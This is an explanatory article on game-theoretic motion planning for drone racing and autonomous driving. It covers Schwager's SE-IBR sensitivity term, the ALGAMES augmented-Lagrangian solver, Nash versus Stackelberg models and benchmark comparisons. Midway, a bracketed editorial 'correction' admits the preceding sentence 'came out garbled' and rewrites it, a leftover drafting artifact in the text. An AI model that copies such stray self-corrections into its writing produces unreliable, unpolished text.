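# Mac Schwager's game-theoretic planning for drone racing and autonomous driving

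## Why treat other drones and cars as players in a game?

Game-theoretic planning is a method for choosing a robot's movements when other agents nearby are choosing theirs. The planner assigns a neighbouring car or drone a goal and a set of limits, then computes that vehicle's path and the robot's together, whereas a conventional planner treats the neighbour as an obstacle whose path it can forecast. Mac Schwager, who leads the Multi-Robot Systems Lab at Stanford University, has published such planners with various co-authors since 2018, first for racing drones and then for cars. The robot that runs the planner, called the ego robot, faces a dynamic game, in which several agents choose actions over time and each one's outcome or options depend on the others' choices.

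The work began with races between two drones. Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018), in *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, described a planner that ran 20 times a second. Riccardo Spica and Eric Cristofalo worked with Schwager at Stanford; Davide Falanga and Davide Scaramuzza were in Zurich, and Eduardo Montijano was in Zaragoza. Spica, Cristofalo and colleagues (2020), in a journal article with the same title, extended the method from constant-altitude flight to three-dimensional courses and called it sensitivity-enhanced iterative best response (SE-IBR). Zijian Wang led the extension to more than two racers. Wang, Spica and Schwager (2020), in *Game Theoretic Motion Planning for Multi-robot Racing*, flew four quadrotors, and Wang, Taubner and Schwager (2020), in *Multi-agent sensitivity enhanced iterative best response*, addressed many-drone racing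 in three dimensions.

Mingyu Wang led the move to cars, with a team that included John Talbot and J. Christian Gerdes. *Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapted the planner to the way a car steers and to limits on curvature and acceleration. The team raced two scale cars against each other and a full-size car against a simulated one. The same five authors extended the planner to several vehicles in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Multivehicle Competitive Scenarios* (2021). Meanwhile, Schwager had begun working on ordinary traffic with Simon Le Cleac'h at Stanford and Zachary Manchester at Carnegie Mellon. Their solver ALGAMES, which computes all agents' plans at once, appeared at a conference in 2020 and in fuller form in *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021). *LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h,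 Schwager and Manchester, 2020; journal version 2021) added a way to estimate other drivers' goals while driving.

The Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's research arm, helped fund ALGAMES, LUCIDGames and the drone-racing papers, along with American defence and science agencies. In each paper, the authors state that the conclusions are theirs and not Toyota's. Other groups still build on this work. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which presents a planner for road traffic, and *SGTP* (2026), which presents one for multi-vehicle racing, both cite the 2021 car-racing paper.

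### A car that cannot leave the ramp

Suppose a self-driving car on a ramp has to merge into a dense line of traffic. The usual design, which roboticists call predict-then-plan, first forecasts where every other car will be over the next few seconds, perhaps by assuming that each holds its lane and speed. It then looks for a path that stays clear of those forecast positions. If the gaps in the traffic are a little shorter than the merging car needs, the planner finds no safe path, so the car slows down and waits. If the traffic never thins, the car stays on the ramp.

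A human driver in the same place would edge towards the lane, and the driver behind the gap would probably slow down. The forecast cannot include that response because the first stage finished before the ego car had a plan. Better sensors would not help much, because a forecast that perfectly describes what the others will do if the ego car stays on the ramp may still be wrong about what they will do if it starts to move over.

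This is the frozen robot problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, described it for robots among pedestrians. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. Le Cleac'h and colleagues attribute this to the false assumption that other agents will not yield. Spica and colleagues mention a second symptom, the "reciprocal dance", in which two agents keep dodging each other's forecast paths, like two people who meet in a corridor.

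Planning for everyone together removes that assumption, and in a simulated highway merge ALGAMES rarely froze where a predict-then-plan controller usually did. But it requires other assumptions. Spica and colleagues assume that the agents do not tell each other their plans, that they know each other's goals and constraints, and that they react to avoid collisions. The second assumption is reasonable on a race track, where everybody wants to win, but much harder to justify on a road, and LUCIDGames was developed to address this.

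### Replanning, constraints and what a constraint costs

Schwager's game-theoretic planners and the baseline planners they compete against both use model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon planning. The robot plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step, and plans again from wherever it has ended up. The two kinds of planner differ in what they compute in each cycle. The baseline forecasts what its opponent will do, then plans its own motion. The racing papers call this baseline "MPC", which can mislead newcomers into thinking the game-theoretic planners don't use MPC.

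In each cycle, the planner looks for the best path that satisfies constraints such as the drone's top speed and the track's boundaries. The collision-avoidance constraint requires two agents to stay at least a set distance apart at every planned step. This constraint makes the problem a game because it involves both agents' positions.

Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a number that says how much an agent's best result would improve if the constraint were slightly relaxed. Suppose a drone is stuck behind a slower rival and must stay at least a metre away from it. If reducing that distance to 99 centimetres would let the drone get a little further round the track, the multiplier is positive. If the rival is half a lap away, the extra centimetre makes no difference and the multiplier is zero. Spica and colleagues point out that when no collision constraint binds, the racing game splits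 into two separate planning problems, and each drone's best strategy is to fly as far along the track as it can.

### One gap and two cars

When each agent's best path depends on the other's, game theory gives a planner several kinds of solution to look for, and a simplified version of the merge is enough to show how they differ. The ramp car can take the gap or wait. The highway car can hold its speed, which closes the gap, or ease off. Suppose waiting delays the ramp car by three seconds and easing off delays the highway car by one.

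| | Highway car holds its speed | Highway car eases off |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp car takes the gap | Collision, so not allowed | Ramp car loses 0 s, highway car 1 s |
| Ramp car waits | Ramp car loses 3 s, highway car 0 s | Ramp car loses 3 s, highway car 1 s |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own plan. The table has two equilibria. In the first, the ramp car goes and the highway car eases off. The ramp car would gain nothing by waiting, and the highway car cannot speed up without a crash. In the second, the highway car holds its speed and the ramp car waits, and again neither can do better by changing only its own plan. The bottom-right outcome is not an equilibrium, because the ramp car would do better by taking the open gap. The definition does not favour either equilibrium, although the first wastes a third as much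 time as the second.

Strictly, these are generalized Nash equilibria, because one agent's plan can limit which plans the others are allowed. When the highway car holds its speed, taking the gap is ruled out for the ramp car, not just penalized. Le Cleac'h and colleagues point out that robotics differs in this way from economics, where agents usually affect each other through their payoffs and seldom through shared limits.

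A Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution when one agent, the leader, commits first and the other, the follower, responds. If the ramp car is the leader, it takes the gap because the highway car will then ease off, but if the highway car is the leader, it holds its speed. In this example, the choice of leader determines which car goes first, which the Nash definition left open.

### Why the group chose Nash

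Schwager and his co-authors look for Nash equilibria in both the racing and the driving work, mainly because the agents have symmetric information. Spica and colleagues argue that in a drone race or on a road, no agent knows more about the others' intentions than they know about its own, so it is inaccurate to model one agent as seeing another's plan before choosing its own.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that if each car's costs depend only on its own movements, such as reaching a certain place without braking hard, a leader that commits to a complete path can ignore the collision constraint. It can drive as if the road were empty because only the follower has to avoid a crash. This makes the leader too aggressive or the follower too passive. They credit the point to Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*.

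The racing papers make the opposite criticism, that Stackelberg models could make a robot too conservative. Both criticisms can be right, because committing first is not always an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, the player who shows a hand first loses. When two drivers want the same gap and both want to avoid a crash, the one who commits first gets it. Which situation an encounter resembles has to be argued case by case.

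Researchers who favor leader-follower models want the car to use its influence on other drivers. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) argue that treating other drivers as moving obstacles makes a car defensive and hard to read. They modelled the human driver as someone who plans optimally in response to the car, with preferences learned from driving data. Without being programmed to send these signals, the resulting car merged in front of a person to make them slow down, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the other driver would go first. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) reported that such a car was more efficient than one that treated people as obstacles, though they granted that the older approach is physically safe. Influence runs both ways between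 car and driver, but Sadigh uses a Stackelberg (leader-follower) game in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* because a computer can solve this approximation quickly.

In car racing, treating the rival as a player can also produce blocking. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing*, gave each of two miniature race cars a short list of candidate paths and tabulated the results. In one example, both cars make the most progress on the same middle line (0.88 metres against 0.83 for the car in front, 0.86 against 0.81 for the one behind) but crash if both take it. If a crash lowers both cars' payoffs, the table has the same shape as the merge, with two Nash equilibria in which one car or the other takes the middle line. In the Stackelberg solution, the car in front takes it. Liniger and Lygeros then added a reward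 for being ahead at the end of the planning period, and found that the Stackelberg solution blocks the rival whenever a blocking path exists, whereas the Nash solution blocks only in particular cases. Spica and colleagues reply that this blocking was written into the payoffs, while in their own planner it emerges from a term that estimates how far the opponent will yield.

The better argument for using a Nash equilibrium on the road seems to be that a merge has no natural leader, unlike a race, where the car in front has that role.

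[Correction to the last sentence, which came out garbled. It should read: "A merge offers none, and that is probably the better argument for Nash on the road."]

Fisac and colleagues, including Sadigh, focused instead on what the follower can see. The earlier leader-follower work required the human driver to observe, or predict exactly, the car's whole future path, which they call hardly realistic beyond very short horizons. They kept the leader and follower but had the human respond only to the car's current action, one step at a time, and allowed for noisy human choices. The field still has not settled on one model. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, survey work that uses both Nash and Stackelberg models.

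### Racing and driving are different games

In a two-drone race, each drone tries to maximise its own position along the track minus its rival's at the end of the planning period. The game is zero-sum because one drone's gain is exactly the other's loss. A drone can affect its rival's progress only through the collision constraint, by being in the way. Liniger and Lygeros prefer to model racing as a non-zero-sum game because neither car benefits from a crash.

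Drivers in traffic have different goals, but these goals aren't necessarily opposed. Stanford's *Game Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving* gives the examples of reaching a desired speed and keeping to a certain lane. A zero-sum model doesn't fit such goals well. In *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin object that it forces the ego car to prepare for the worst that everyone else could do, which leads to extremely conservative paths.

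Spica and his co-authors present racing as a prototype for situations in which robots must act among others without cooperating. In their 2018 paper, they argue that robots outside the factory have to deal with people and machines that do not share their plans, and a race is a simple case of this. Nobody would expect racers to announce their next move, and human drivers can exchange little more than basic signals with a self-driving car. The analogy is sound for communication but weaker on goals, because a racing planner is rewarded for making its opponent give way, and a car on a public road should not be.

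### Fixed plans and rules that respond

An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions, such as "brake for half a second, then hold this speed". A feedback strategy is a rule that responds to the state of the world, such as "brake whenever the gap is under ten metres". ALGAMES and LUCIDGames compute open-loop Nash equilibria, in which each agent's whole sequence is the best reply to the others' sequences, given where everyone is now.

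On its own, such a plan would be useless once another driver did something unexpected, but replanning fixes much of this. Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran ALGAMES in an MPC loop that updated the plan more than 60 times a second on average, so the robot could respond quickly to surprises even though no single plan could.

Some of the gap remains because each new plan still treats the others' future actions as a fixed sequence. It cannot include a conditional move such as "start to move over, and go through with it only if the other car brakes". The planner of Fisac and colleagues can compute such plans, looking five seconds ahead in half-second steps, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, and they kept to two cars and a simplified model of motion. Le Cleac'h and colleagues leave feedback equilibria to future work. The same limitation affects racing, where a drone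 that takes its rival's path as given has no reason to get in the rival's way.

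## How does the racing planner make an opponent give way?

The racing planner gives the drone a reason to make its opponent give way by adding a term to the drone's goal that estimates how much progress the opponent will lose by keeping its distance. This term is the "sensitivity" in sensitivity-enhanced iterative best response (SE-IBR). Spica and colleagues derive it from the opponent's planning problem, which the drone already has to solve to predict where the opponent will go.

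### The race as an optimisation problem

Call the ego drone i and the opponent j. A plan, written θ, is a list of waypoints and the movements between them. The planner treats each drone as a point that can move in any direction, and leaves tilt and thrust to a separate controller. A drone's progress, s, is how far along the track's centre line its last waypoint lies. The ego drone looks for the plan that will

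maximise sᵢ(θᵢ) − sⱼ(θⱼ)

while keeping to its top speed, staying on the track and remaining at least a distance d from the opponent at every waypoint.

In iterative best response (IBR), the ego drone computes its best plan against a guess at the opponent's plan, then computes the opponent's best plan against that plan, and repeats until neither changes. It computes both plans itself because the drones do not communicate. If the plans stop changing, each is a best response to the other, so together they form a Nash equilibrium.

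When it is the ego drone's turn to plan, the opponent's plan is fixed, so the opponent's progress sⱼ is a constant. Maximising sᵢ − sⱼ then gives the same answer as maximising the ego drone's own progress sᵢ. A drone that leads on a wide straight will therefore fly straight ahead and leave the rest of the track open. It could slow the opponent by moving across the track, but that effect only appears in the next turn, when the opponent has to plan around it.

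### What the opponent loses

Vⱼ(θᵢ) is the most progress the opponent can make once the ego drone's plan θᵢ is fixed. Ideally, the ego drone would maximise sᵢ(θᵢ) − αVⱼ(θᵢ), where α ≥ 0 sets how much the opponent's loss counts. But Vⱼ has no convenient formula, and computing it exactly would mean solving the opponent's problem again for every plan the ego drone considers. Spica and colleagues instead use its slope, which is how much Vⱼ changes for a small change in θᵢ.

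The slope follows from the opponent's Lagrange multiplier. Write the distance limit as γⱼ ≤ 0, where γⱼ is d minus the distance between the drones, and suppose that the limit binds, so γⱼ = 0. (The opponent's other limits do not depend on the ego drone's plan and drop out.)

1. At the opponent's best plan, the only way to gain more progress is to break the limit. The multiplier μⱼ is the rate of exchange between the two: dsⱼ/dθⱼ = μⱼ ∂γⱼ/∂θⱼ.
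2. If the ego drone shifts its plan by a small amount dθᵢ, the opponent has to shift its own by some dθⱼ that keeps γⱼ at zero. So (∂γⱼ/∂θⱼ)dθⱼ = −(∂γⱼ/∂θᵢ)dθᵢ.
3. The opponent's progress changes by (dsⱼ/dθⱼ)dθⱼ. Putting the first two steps together, that equals −μⱼ(∂γⱼ/∂θᵢ)dθᵢ.

The opponent's best result therefore changes at the rate −μⱼ ∂γⱼ/∂θᵢ. The ego drone wants that result to fall, so the minus sign becomes a plus, and in each turn it solves

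maximise sᵢ(θᵢ) + αμⱼ(∂γⱼ/∂θᵢ)θᵢ

A solver that finds the opponent's plan normally finds its multipliers too, so the new term needs no extra optimisation. However, the term is only a local estimate that assumes the same limits still bind after the shift, and it can be badly wrong if the opponent could take another route.

For the distance limit, ∂γⱼ/∂θᵢ at each waypoint is β, the unit vector pointing from the ego drone to the opponent. The extra term rewards the ego drone for moving towards the opponent's predicted position, but only at waypoints where the opponent is already losing progress to avoid it.

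### A worked example

As an illustration, take a straight track that runs in the direction t = (1, 0), where the first number is distance forwards and the second is distance to the left. The opponent is close behind the ego drone, to its left, and is trying to come past. The arrow towards it is β = (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose that each centimetre of separation costs the opponent a centimetre of progress, so μ = 1, and set α = 0.5. Looking only at the last waypoint, the ego drone now wants to get as far as it can in the direction

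t + αμβ = (1, 0) + 0.5 × 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, 0.4)

which is about 30 degrees to the left, towards the opponent's line. If the opponent had a clear path, μ would be 0 and the preferred direction would be straight ahead.

For every 10 centimetres it flies this way instead of straight ahead, the ego drone loses about 1.3 centimetres of progress, while the opponent loses about 4.8 by the linear estimate. Even at half weight, the opponent's loss is larger than the ego drone's. With α = 2, the preferred direction would be (−0.2, 1.6), which points slightly backwards, and the ego drone would give up all its forward progress to stay in the opponent's way. Spica and colleagues therefore call α an aggressiveness factor. For any value of α, the ego drone can move in its preferred direction only as far as its own minimum distance allows.

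### What the theorem covers

SE-IBR changes the goal in every turn, so the plans it settles on might not be an equilibrium of the original race. Spica and colleagues prove a limited guarantee that they are (Theorem 1). If both drones respect the same minimum distance and the turns converge, the resulting plans satisfy the first-order conditions for a Nash equilibrium. Roughly, this means that neither drone can improve its result by slightly changing its own plan.

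These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A drone that plans to pass on the left may be unable to improve its plan with small adjustments, yet do better by passing on the right. The theorem also does not show that the turns converge, but Spica and colleagues found that they did in practice, fast enough for real-time planning.

The proof also needs α to be small enough that each drone's multiplier is at least α times the other's. This restricts the kind of blocking that the theorem covers. In an equilibrium of the original race, neither drone could get further along the track by changing only its own plan. A drone that gives up progress just to hold its opponent back could get further by flying straight, so the theorem does not cover that kind of block. It does cover cases where several equilibria exist and the drone ends up in one that suits it. Spica and colleagues describe the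 purpose of the term in much the same way, as a bias towards equilibria that favour the ego drone.

A racing drone cannot wait for the plans to converge perfectly, so the planner stops after a maximum number of turns and starts each new cycle from the last cycle's plans. It always finishes with an extra turn for the ego drone, so that the plan the drone flies respects its own limits. Within each turn, the planner replaces the curved limits with simpler approximations and improves the plan step by step. This is quick, but the plan can settle on the worse side for overtaking.

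### Races against two baselines

Spica and colleagues raced SE-IBR, which their plots label GTP for "game theoretic planner", against two other planners. The MPC baseline assumes that its opponent will fly parallel to the track at top speed, whatever happens. The IBR baseline solves for each drone's plan in turn, as SE-IBR does, but lacks the sensitivity term. In every simulated race the faster drone started behind the slower one, so it had to overtake to win. The faster and slower drones' speeds were 0.6 and 0.5 metres per second on a flat course, and 2.0 and 1.8 on a course with changes in height. The results against MPC were similar on both courses. The races against IBR used only the second.

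| Slower drone, in front | Faster drone, behind | Races won by the drone in front |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | SE-IBR | about 70% |
| SE-IBR | MPC | about 80% |
| IBR | SE-IBR | under 30% |
| SE-IBR | IBR | about 60% |

SE-IBR won about 30% of its races against MPC when it had to overtake and about 80% when it had to defend. Spica and colleagues conclude that it significantly outperforms MPC. The margin looks smaller given the starting order, because MPC also won about 70% of the races it started in front. The tests included no races between two MPC drones, which would have shown how much the head start helps. The gap between SE-IBR and IBR is much wider and more informative, since the two planners differ only in the sensitivity term.

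SE-IBR had so much trouble overtaking MPC because it assumes that its opponent is also using SE-IBR. When it comes up behind a slower drone, it predicts a block, so it swings sideways more than it needs to and loses time. The MPC drone does not block. It predicts that other drones will fly straight on, and it often makes room for one that comes alongside. The same mistake does little harm when SE-IBR is defending, and the traces show it moving across the track in front of MPC, especially on the last straight. Spica and colleagues had already noticed the problem in 2018 and suggested that the planner should learn its opponent's strategy during the race.

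The 2018 version also included a third opponent, reciprocal velocity obstacles (RVO), a method that picks a safe velocity at each moment without planning ahead. Spica and colleagues ran 900 races, and RVO lost all 600 in which it took part, half of them to MPC. They attributed these losses mainly to RVO's failure to cut corners, so these races provide little evidence about the value of game theory.

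### Real drones

For the 2020 article, Spica and colleagues built an indoor oval about ten metres by six, with a track about a metre wide and two gates at different heights. One gate had room for only one drone at a time. The faster drone, again behind, flew at up to 0.6 metres per second and the slower at 0.5.

SE-IBR passed the MPC drone in half of the laps, and MPC never passed SE-IBR. When SE-IBR flew against itself, the faster drone passed once in 19 runs. This difference is probably the best evidence that the planner can defend a lead, because the drone behind used the same planner and speed limit in both cases, and only the planner in front changed. But the number of laps was small, and part of the difference may come from the drone behind, whose planner predicted a block in both cases and was correct only against SE-IBR.

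A motion-capture system gave each drone its own position, and a laptop computed the plans and sent them over Wi-Fi. But each drone had to find its opponent with its own camera, by tracking a coloured ball mounted on top. The game-theoretic plan included a predicted path for the opponent, which the ego drone also used to point its camera and to estimate the opponent's position when the ball went out of view.

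Spica and colleagues attribute the low speed to the demands of planning and vision in real time. In a further test without onboard vision, an SE-IBR drone both passed and blocked an MPC drone, with speed limits of 1.25 and 1.0 metres per second. They considered these speeds within the range of single-drone racing experiments at the time.

### More drones, and cars

With several opponents, the ego drone has to consider what each one will lose by avoiding it. Zijian Wang and colleagues extended the sensitivity term to this case and reported that the planner largely outperformed an MPC baseline in simulation. Besides blocking and overtaking, they saw it nudge and threaten its rivals, which they compare to how people race.

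Because a car has to steer into a rival's path, while a drone can slide sideways, Mingyu Wang and colleagues changed how the planner describes movement. They represented each path as a chain of polynomial curves and used a "bicycle" model, which reduces the car to one front and one rear wheel and ties its direction of travel to its steering. They kept the sensitivity term, and the cars still blocked, feinted and took openings to overtake. The planner significantly outperformed MPC in detailed simulations and in the races with scale and full-size cars. The full-size car raced a simulated rival, which let the team test the planner on a real vehicle without risking a collision with another car.

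### Faster racers since 2025

Drones now fly faster than they did in the 2020 results. *Curriculum-Based Iterative Self-Play for Scalable Multi-Drone Racing* (Akgün, 2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a control program improves by trial and error. In this method, called CRUISE, a simulated drone first learns to fly the course in five stages, with rising speeds and stricter penalties for crashing. It then races against frozen copies of itself, which are replaced whenever it beats them often enough.

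Akgün compared CRUISE with the many-drone version of SE-IBR by Zijian Wang and colleagues. On a ring-shaped track with two drones, CRUISE averaged 4.4 metres per second and SE-IBR averaged 2.3. The speeds were almost the same with four drones, but CRUISE completed 93.5% of its runs without a collision and SE-IBR only 50%. On a figure-of-eight track, CRUISE was again about twice as fast, but SE-IBR completed all of its four-drone runs safely, compared with 97% for CRUISE. Crowding alone therefore cannot explain SE-IBR's collisions on the ring.

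The difference in speed is large, but it depends partly on SE-IBR's top speed, which is a limit the user sets. Akgün found no public code for SE-IBR and reimplemented it from the published description, so the result reflects the limit used in that version. Akgün also measured speed, lap time and safe completion, not how often one method beat the other in a direct race. CRUISE may well be the better racer, but Akgün did not test SE-IBR's main ability, which is holding up a faster opponent.

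That skill no longer needs an explicit term either. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) rewarded drones mainly for reaching each gate and completing the lap before an opponent. The drones learned to overtake and block, including on real quadrotors.

Researchers still develop planners that compute best responses during the race. Papuc (2025), in a thesis at Delft, computed open-loop Nash equilibria for drone racing and included blocking strategies. The 2026 planner *SGTP*, so far tested on simulated cars, still plans in turns and, like SE-IBR, ends with an extra turn for the ego car, but it searches differently within each turn. It generates 128 random variations on the current plan, simulates them all at once on a graphics processor, discards those that would leave the track or come too close to another car, and picks the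 best of the rest.

This takes 0.095 seconds per planning cycle on average. A baseline modelled on the Schwager group's 2021 car planner, which solves a conventional optimisation problem in each turn, took 1.903 seconds, far too slow for a race. SGTP won 95% of its 42 races and the baseline won 86%. In each race, the ego car faced two slower cars running the same planner as it did, so SGTP and the baseline never raced each other. The ego car won if it covered more ground than the other two, even if it never passed them. The two planners differed more in overtaking, with SGTP finishing ahead of 75% of the cars that had started in front of it and the baseline finishing ahead of 11%.

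SGTP also handles blocking differently from SE-IBR. It replaces the sensitivity term with a direct reward for lining up with a car close behind, similar to the reward for staying ahead that Liniger and Lygeros used in 2017.

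## How does ALGAMES plan for every car at once?

ALGAMES sets out the conditions that all the cars' plans must meet at an equilibrium and solves them together as one system of equations, whereas SE-IBR plans for the vehicles in turn. The "AL" in its name stands for "augmented Lagrangian", the mathematical method that keeps the planned paths apart.

### Each car's problem

The ego car plans for M cars, itself included, over N time steps. Car i chooses its controls Uᵢ, which are its acceleration and rate of turn at each step. All the cars' controls together, written U, determine X, the list of every car's position, heading and speed over time. Each car then has the problem

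minimise Jᵢ(X, Uᵢ) while D(X, U) = 0 and C(X, U) ≤ 0

The cost Jᵢ measures how bad a plan is for car i. In their driving tests, Le Cleac'h and colleagues penalized each car for being far from its target position and speed, for accelerating or turning hard, and for driving closer to another car than a chosen distance. The condition D = 0 requires the cars' motion to match their controls, and C contains the limits. Each car counts as a circle of radius r, so the collision-avoidance constraint for two cars whose centers are a distance d apart is (2r)² − d² ≤ 0 at every step. Similar entries in C keep the cars on the road.

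A set of plans that solves all M problems at once is a generalized Nash equilibrium. The equations treat the ego car the same as every other car.

### From M problems to one

Without constraints, a car's best plan is one where its cost has zero slope in every direction, so that no small change helps. ALGAMES brings in the constraints by giving each car an augmented Lagrangian, which is its cost plus extra terms for the limits:

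Lᵢ = Jᵢ + μᵢᵀD + λᵀC + ½ Σₖ ρₖCₖ²

μᵢ and λ are lists of Lagrange multipliers. Each car has its own μᵢ for the equations of motion, but all the cars share the same λ for the limits. The last term penalizes any violation by its square, weighted by ρ. This term leaves out any limit that the plan already meets and whose multiplier is zero.

The solver then works as follows.

1. It starts from a guess in which every car coasts without using its controls, all multipliers are zero and ρ = 1.
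2. It stacks the slopes of every car's Lᵢ, together with D, into one long list G. The cars' plans are in balance when every entry of G is zero.
3. It takes a Newton step, which means replacing the curved equations with straight-line approximations and solving those. If H is the matrix of G's derivatives and y contains X, U and μ, the step is δy = −H⁻¹G.
4. A line search checks whether the full step brings G closer to zero, and shortens the step until it does. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until G is nearly zero.
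5. The solver updates the multipliers by λ ← max(0, λ + ρC), multiplies ρ by ten, and returns to step 2. It stops when the plans also meet the limits.

### What the multiplier update does

Suppose one car closes the gap x to a parked car by minimizing ½x², but must stay at least a metre away. The constraint is C = 1 − x ≤ 0. For given λ and ρ, the augmented Lagrangian is lowest at x = (λ + ρ)/(1 + ρ).

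| Round | ρ | λ before | Gap found | Violation C | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 m | 0.500 m | 0.500 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.500 | 0.955 m | 0.045 m | 0.955 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.955 | 0.9995 m | 0.0005 m | 1.000 |

In the second round, for instance, λ rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 10 × 0.045, or about 0.955. λ ends close to its true value of 1, which means that allowing the car one centimetre closer would lower its cost by about 0.01. If the car had more room than it needed, C would be negative and λ would fall, but never below zero.

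With a fixed penalty and no multiplier, the car would stop where the pull of its goal balances the push of the penalty, which is always slightly past the limit. In this example, a penalty weight of ρ leaves an error of 1/(1 + ρ) metres. A weight of 100 puts the car a centimetre over the limit, and getting within a millimetre takes a weight of about 1,000. Very large weights make the equations sensitive to small numerical errors, which can slow the solver or stop it from converging. With the update, the multiplier gradually replaces the penalty's push, so moderate weights are enough.

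### Why extra cars are expensive

Most of the computing time goes into the Newton step. Each time step in the plan connects directly only to the next, so the solver can work through them in sequence, and the computing time grows in proportion to their number, N. At each time step, the solver has to solve a set of linear equations that covers every car, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. The computing time per iteration therefore grows as N·M³, where M is the number of cars. Planning twice as far ahead doubles that time, and doubling the number of cars multiplies it by eight.

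The computation for one round of IBR grows only as N·M, but the plans may need many rounds to settle. On a simple test problem, ALGAMES reached the same accuracy 4 to 10 times faster than plain IBR. Le Cleac'h and colleagues did not include SE-IBR in that comparison.

### Speed against iLQGames

They mainly compared ALGAMES with iLQGames, a solver that David Fridovich-Keil and colleagues published in 2020. Rowold, Langmann and colleagues explain in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024) that the solver starts with a guess at every car's path and approximates the game around it, using linear equations for the motion and quadratic ones for the costs. It solves this simpler game exactly, working backwards from the last time step, then simulates the cars forwards to get a better guess, and repeats. In the 2021 tests, iLQGames handled collisions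 with a fixed penalty.

Each figure below is the average of 100 runs with a plan five seconds long.

| Scene | Agents | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 ms | 104 ms |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 ms | 197 ms |
| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 ms | 705 ms |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 ms | 752 ms |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 ms | 362 ms |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 ms | 1,905 ms |

ALGAMES was faster in every case except the four-car merge, where it took almost ten times as long as in the three-car case. The M³ rule predicts only a 2.4-fold increase in time per iteration, so the solver probably needed many more iterations.

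The large gaps in solving speed at the intersection are partly due to tuning. With two and four agents there, iLQGames met the collision limits only after Le Cleac'h and colleagues raised its penalty tenfold, which slowed it down. ALGAMES used the same settings in every test. For a car that meets a new scene every few seconds, not needing to retune the solver may matter more than the difference in speed.

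ALGAMES computes open-loop plans, while iLQGames normally computes feedback strategies. Rowold and colleagues found that these two kinds of equilibrium can produce fundamentally different behaviour in a race, so ALGAMES, though faster, may not give the same solution as iLQGames.

To test reliability, Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran the three-car merge from 1,000 slightly different starts, changing the cars' positions by up to a metre, their speeds by up to 3% and their headings by up to 2.5 degrees. ALGAMES converged in 99.5% of cases and iLQGames in 99.7%. ALGAMES took 110 ms on average and iLQGames 350 ms, matching the "three times faster" in the paper's abstract. These were small changes to a single scene, so the test gives little evidence of how either solver would perform in unfamiliar ones.

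### Replanning on the move

A car that replans constantly can start each time from its previous plan, which makes most updates much quicker. In the three-car merge, with a three-second plan and some noise in the cars' motion, ALGAMES updated the plan 69 times a second on average. The mean update took 14 ms, but the standard deviation was 72 ms. Since times cannot be negative, a spread that wide means that a small share of updates took far longer than the rest. For example, the mean and standard deviation would be the same if one update in 27 took 0.38 seconds and the others took almost no time. A car at 30 metres per second travels 11 metres in 0.38 seconds. The average rate therefore doesn't show how slow the worst updates are, which matters more for safety.

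### The crowded merge

To study the frozen robot problem, Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated a car on a ramp beside three cars on a crowded highway. The gaps were large enough for the merging car to take second or third place, and they counted it as frozen if it waited until all three had passed. They ran 100 six-second simulations with each of two planners, varying the cars' starting positions and headings.

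The baseline planner, which assumed that every other car would go straight at constant speed, froze in 85% of runs. With ALGAMES, the ramp car adjusted its speed gradually and merged into second or third place in 96% of runs.

The ramp car's planner may not have been the only difference between these runs. In the baseline runs, all four cars used the constant-velocity planner. Le Cleac'h and colleagues do not state what the highway cars used in the ALGAMES runs. In their replanning tests, every car followed ALGAMES plans, so the highway cars probably did here too. If so, they made room for the ramp car using the same calculation it used to merge. The experiment is good evidence that joint planning avoids freezing when every car does it, but it doesn't show how a single ALGAMES car would fare among drivers who plan differently.

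### Who goes first, and who gives more room

Le Cleac'h and colleagues started ALGAMES from 20 random guesses in a two-car merge, and each run reached one of two equilibria that differed in which car went first. ALGAMES usually finds the equilibrium nearest to its starting guess because the solver discourages large steps. The researchers consider this useful for replanning, since a car that starts from its last plan is less likely to keep switching between going first and yielding.

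Even after the cars' order is settled, a binding collision constraint can leave a continuous range of equilibria. For example, two cars side by side might both be trying to drive on the same centre line but have to stay two metres apart. Each tries to minimise half the square of its distance from the line. If the left car is a metres from the line, the right car is 2 − a metres from it on the other side, and neither can move closer without breaking the limit. Every value of a from 0, where the left car is on the line, to 2, where the right car is, gives an equilibrium.

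There can be many equilibria because each car could have its own multiplier for the shared limit, which adds two unknowns but only one equation. In a three-car example, Le Cleac'h and colleagues counted 17 binding constraints and found 17 independent directions in which the plans could shift and remain an equilibrium. The two most important directions amounted to favouring one car over the others.

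ALGAMES avoids this ambiguity by using the same multiplier for every car that shares a limit. In the centre-line example, the left car's multiplier is a and the right car's is 2 − a, so they are equal only when a = 1 and each car gives up a metre. The mathematician J. B. Rosen described these solutions, called normalized equilibria, in 1965. Le Cleac'h and colleagues interpret the equal multipliers as a form of fairness, because both cars are penalized equally for breaking the limit.

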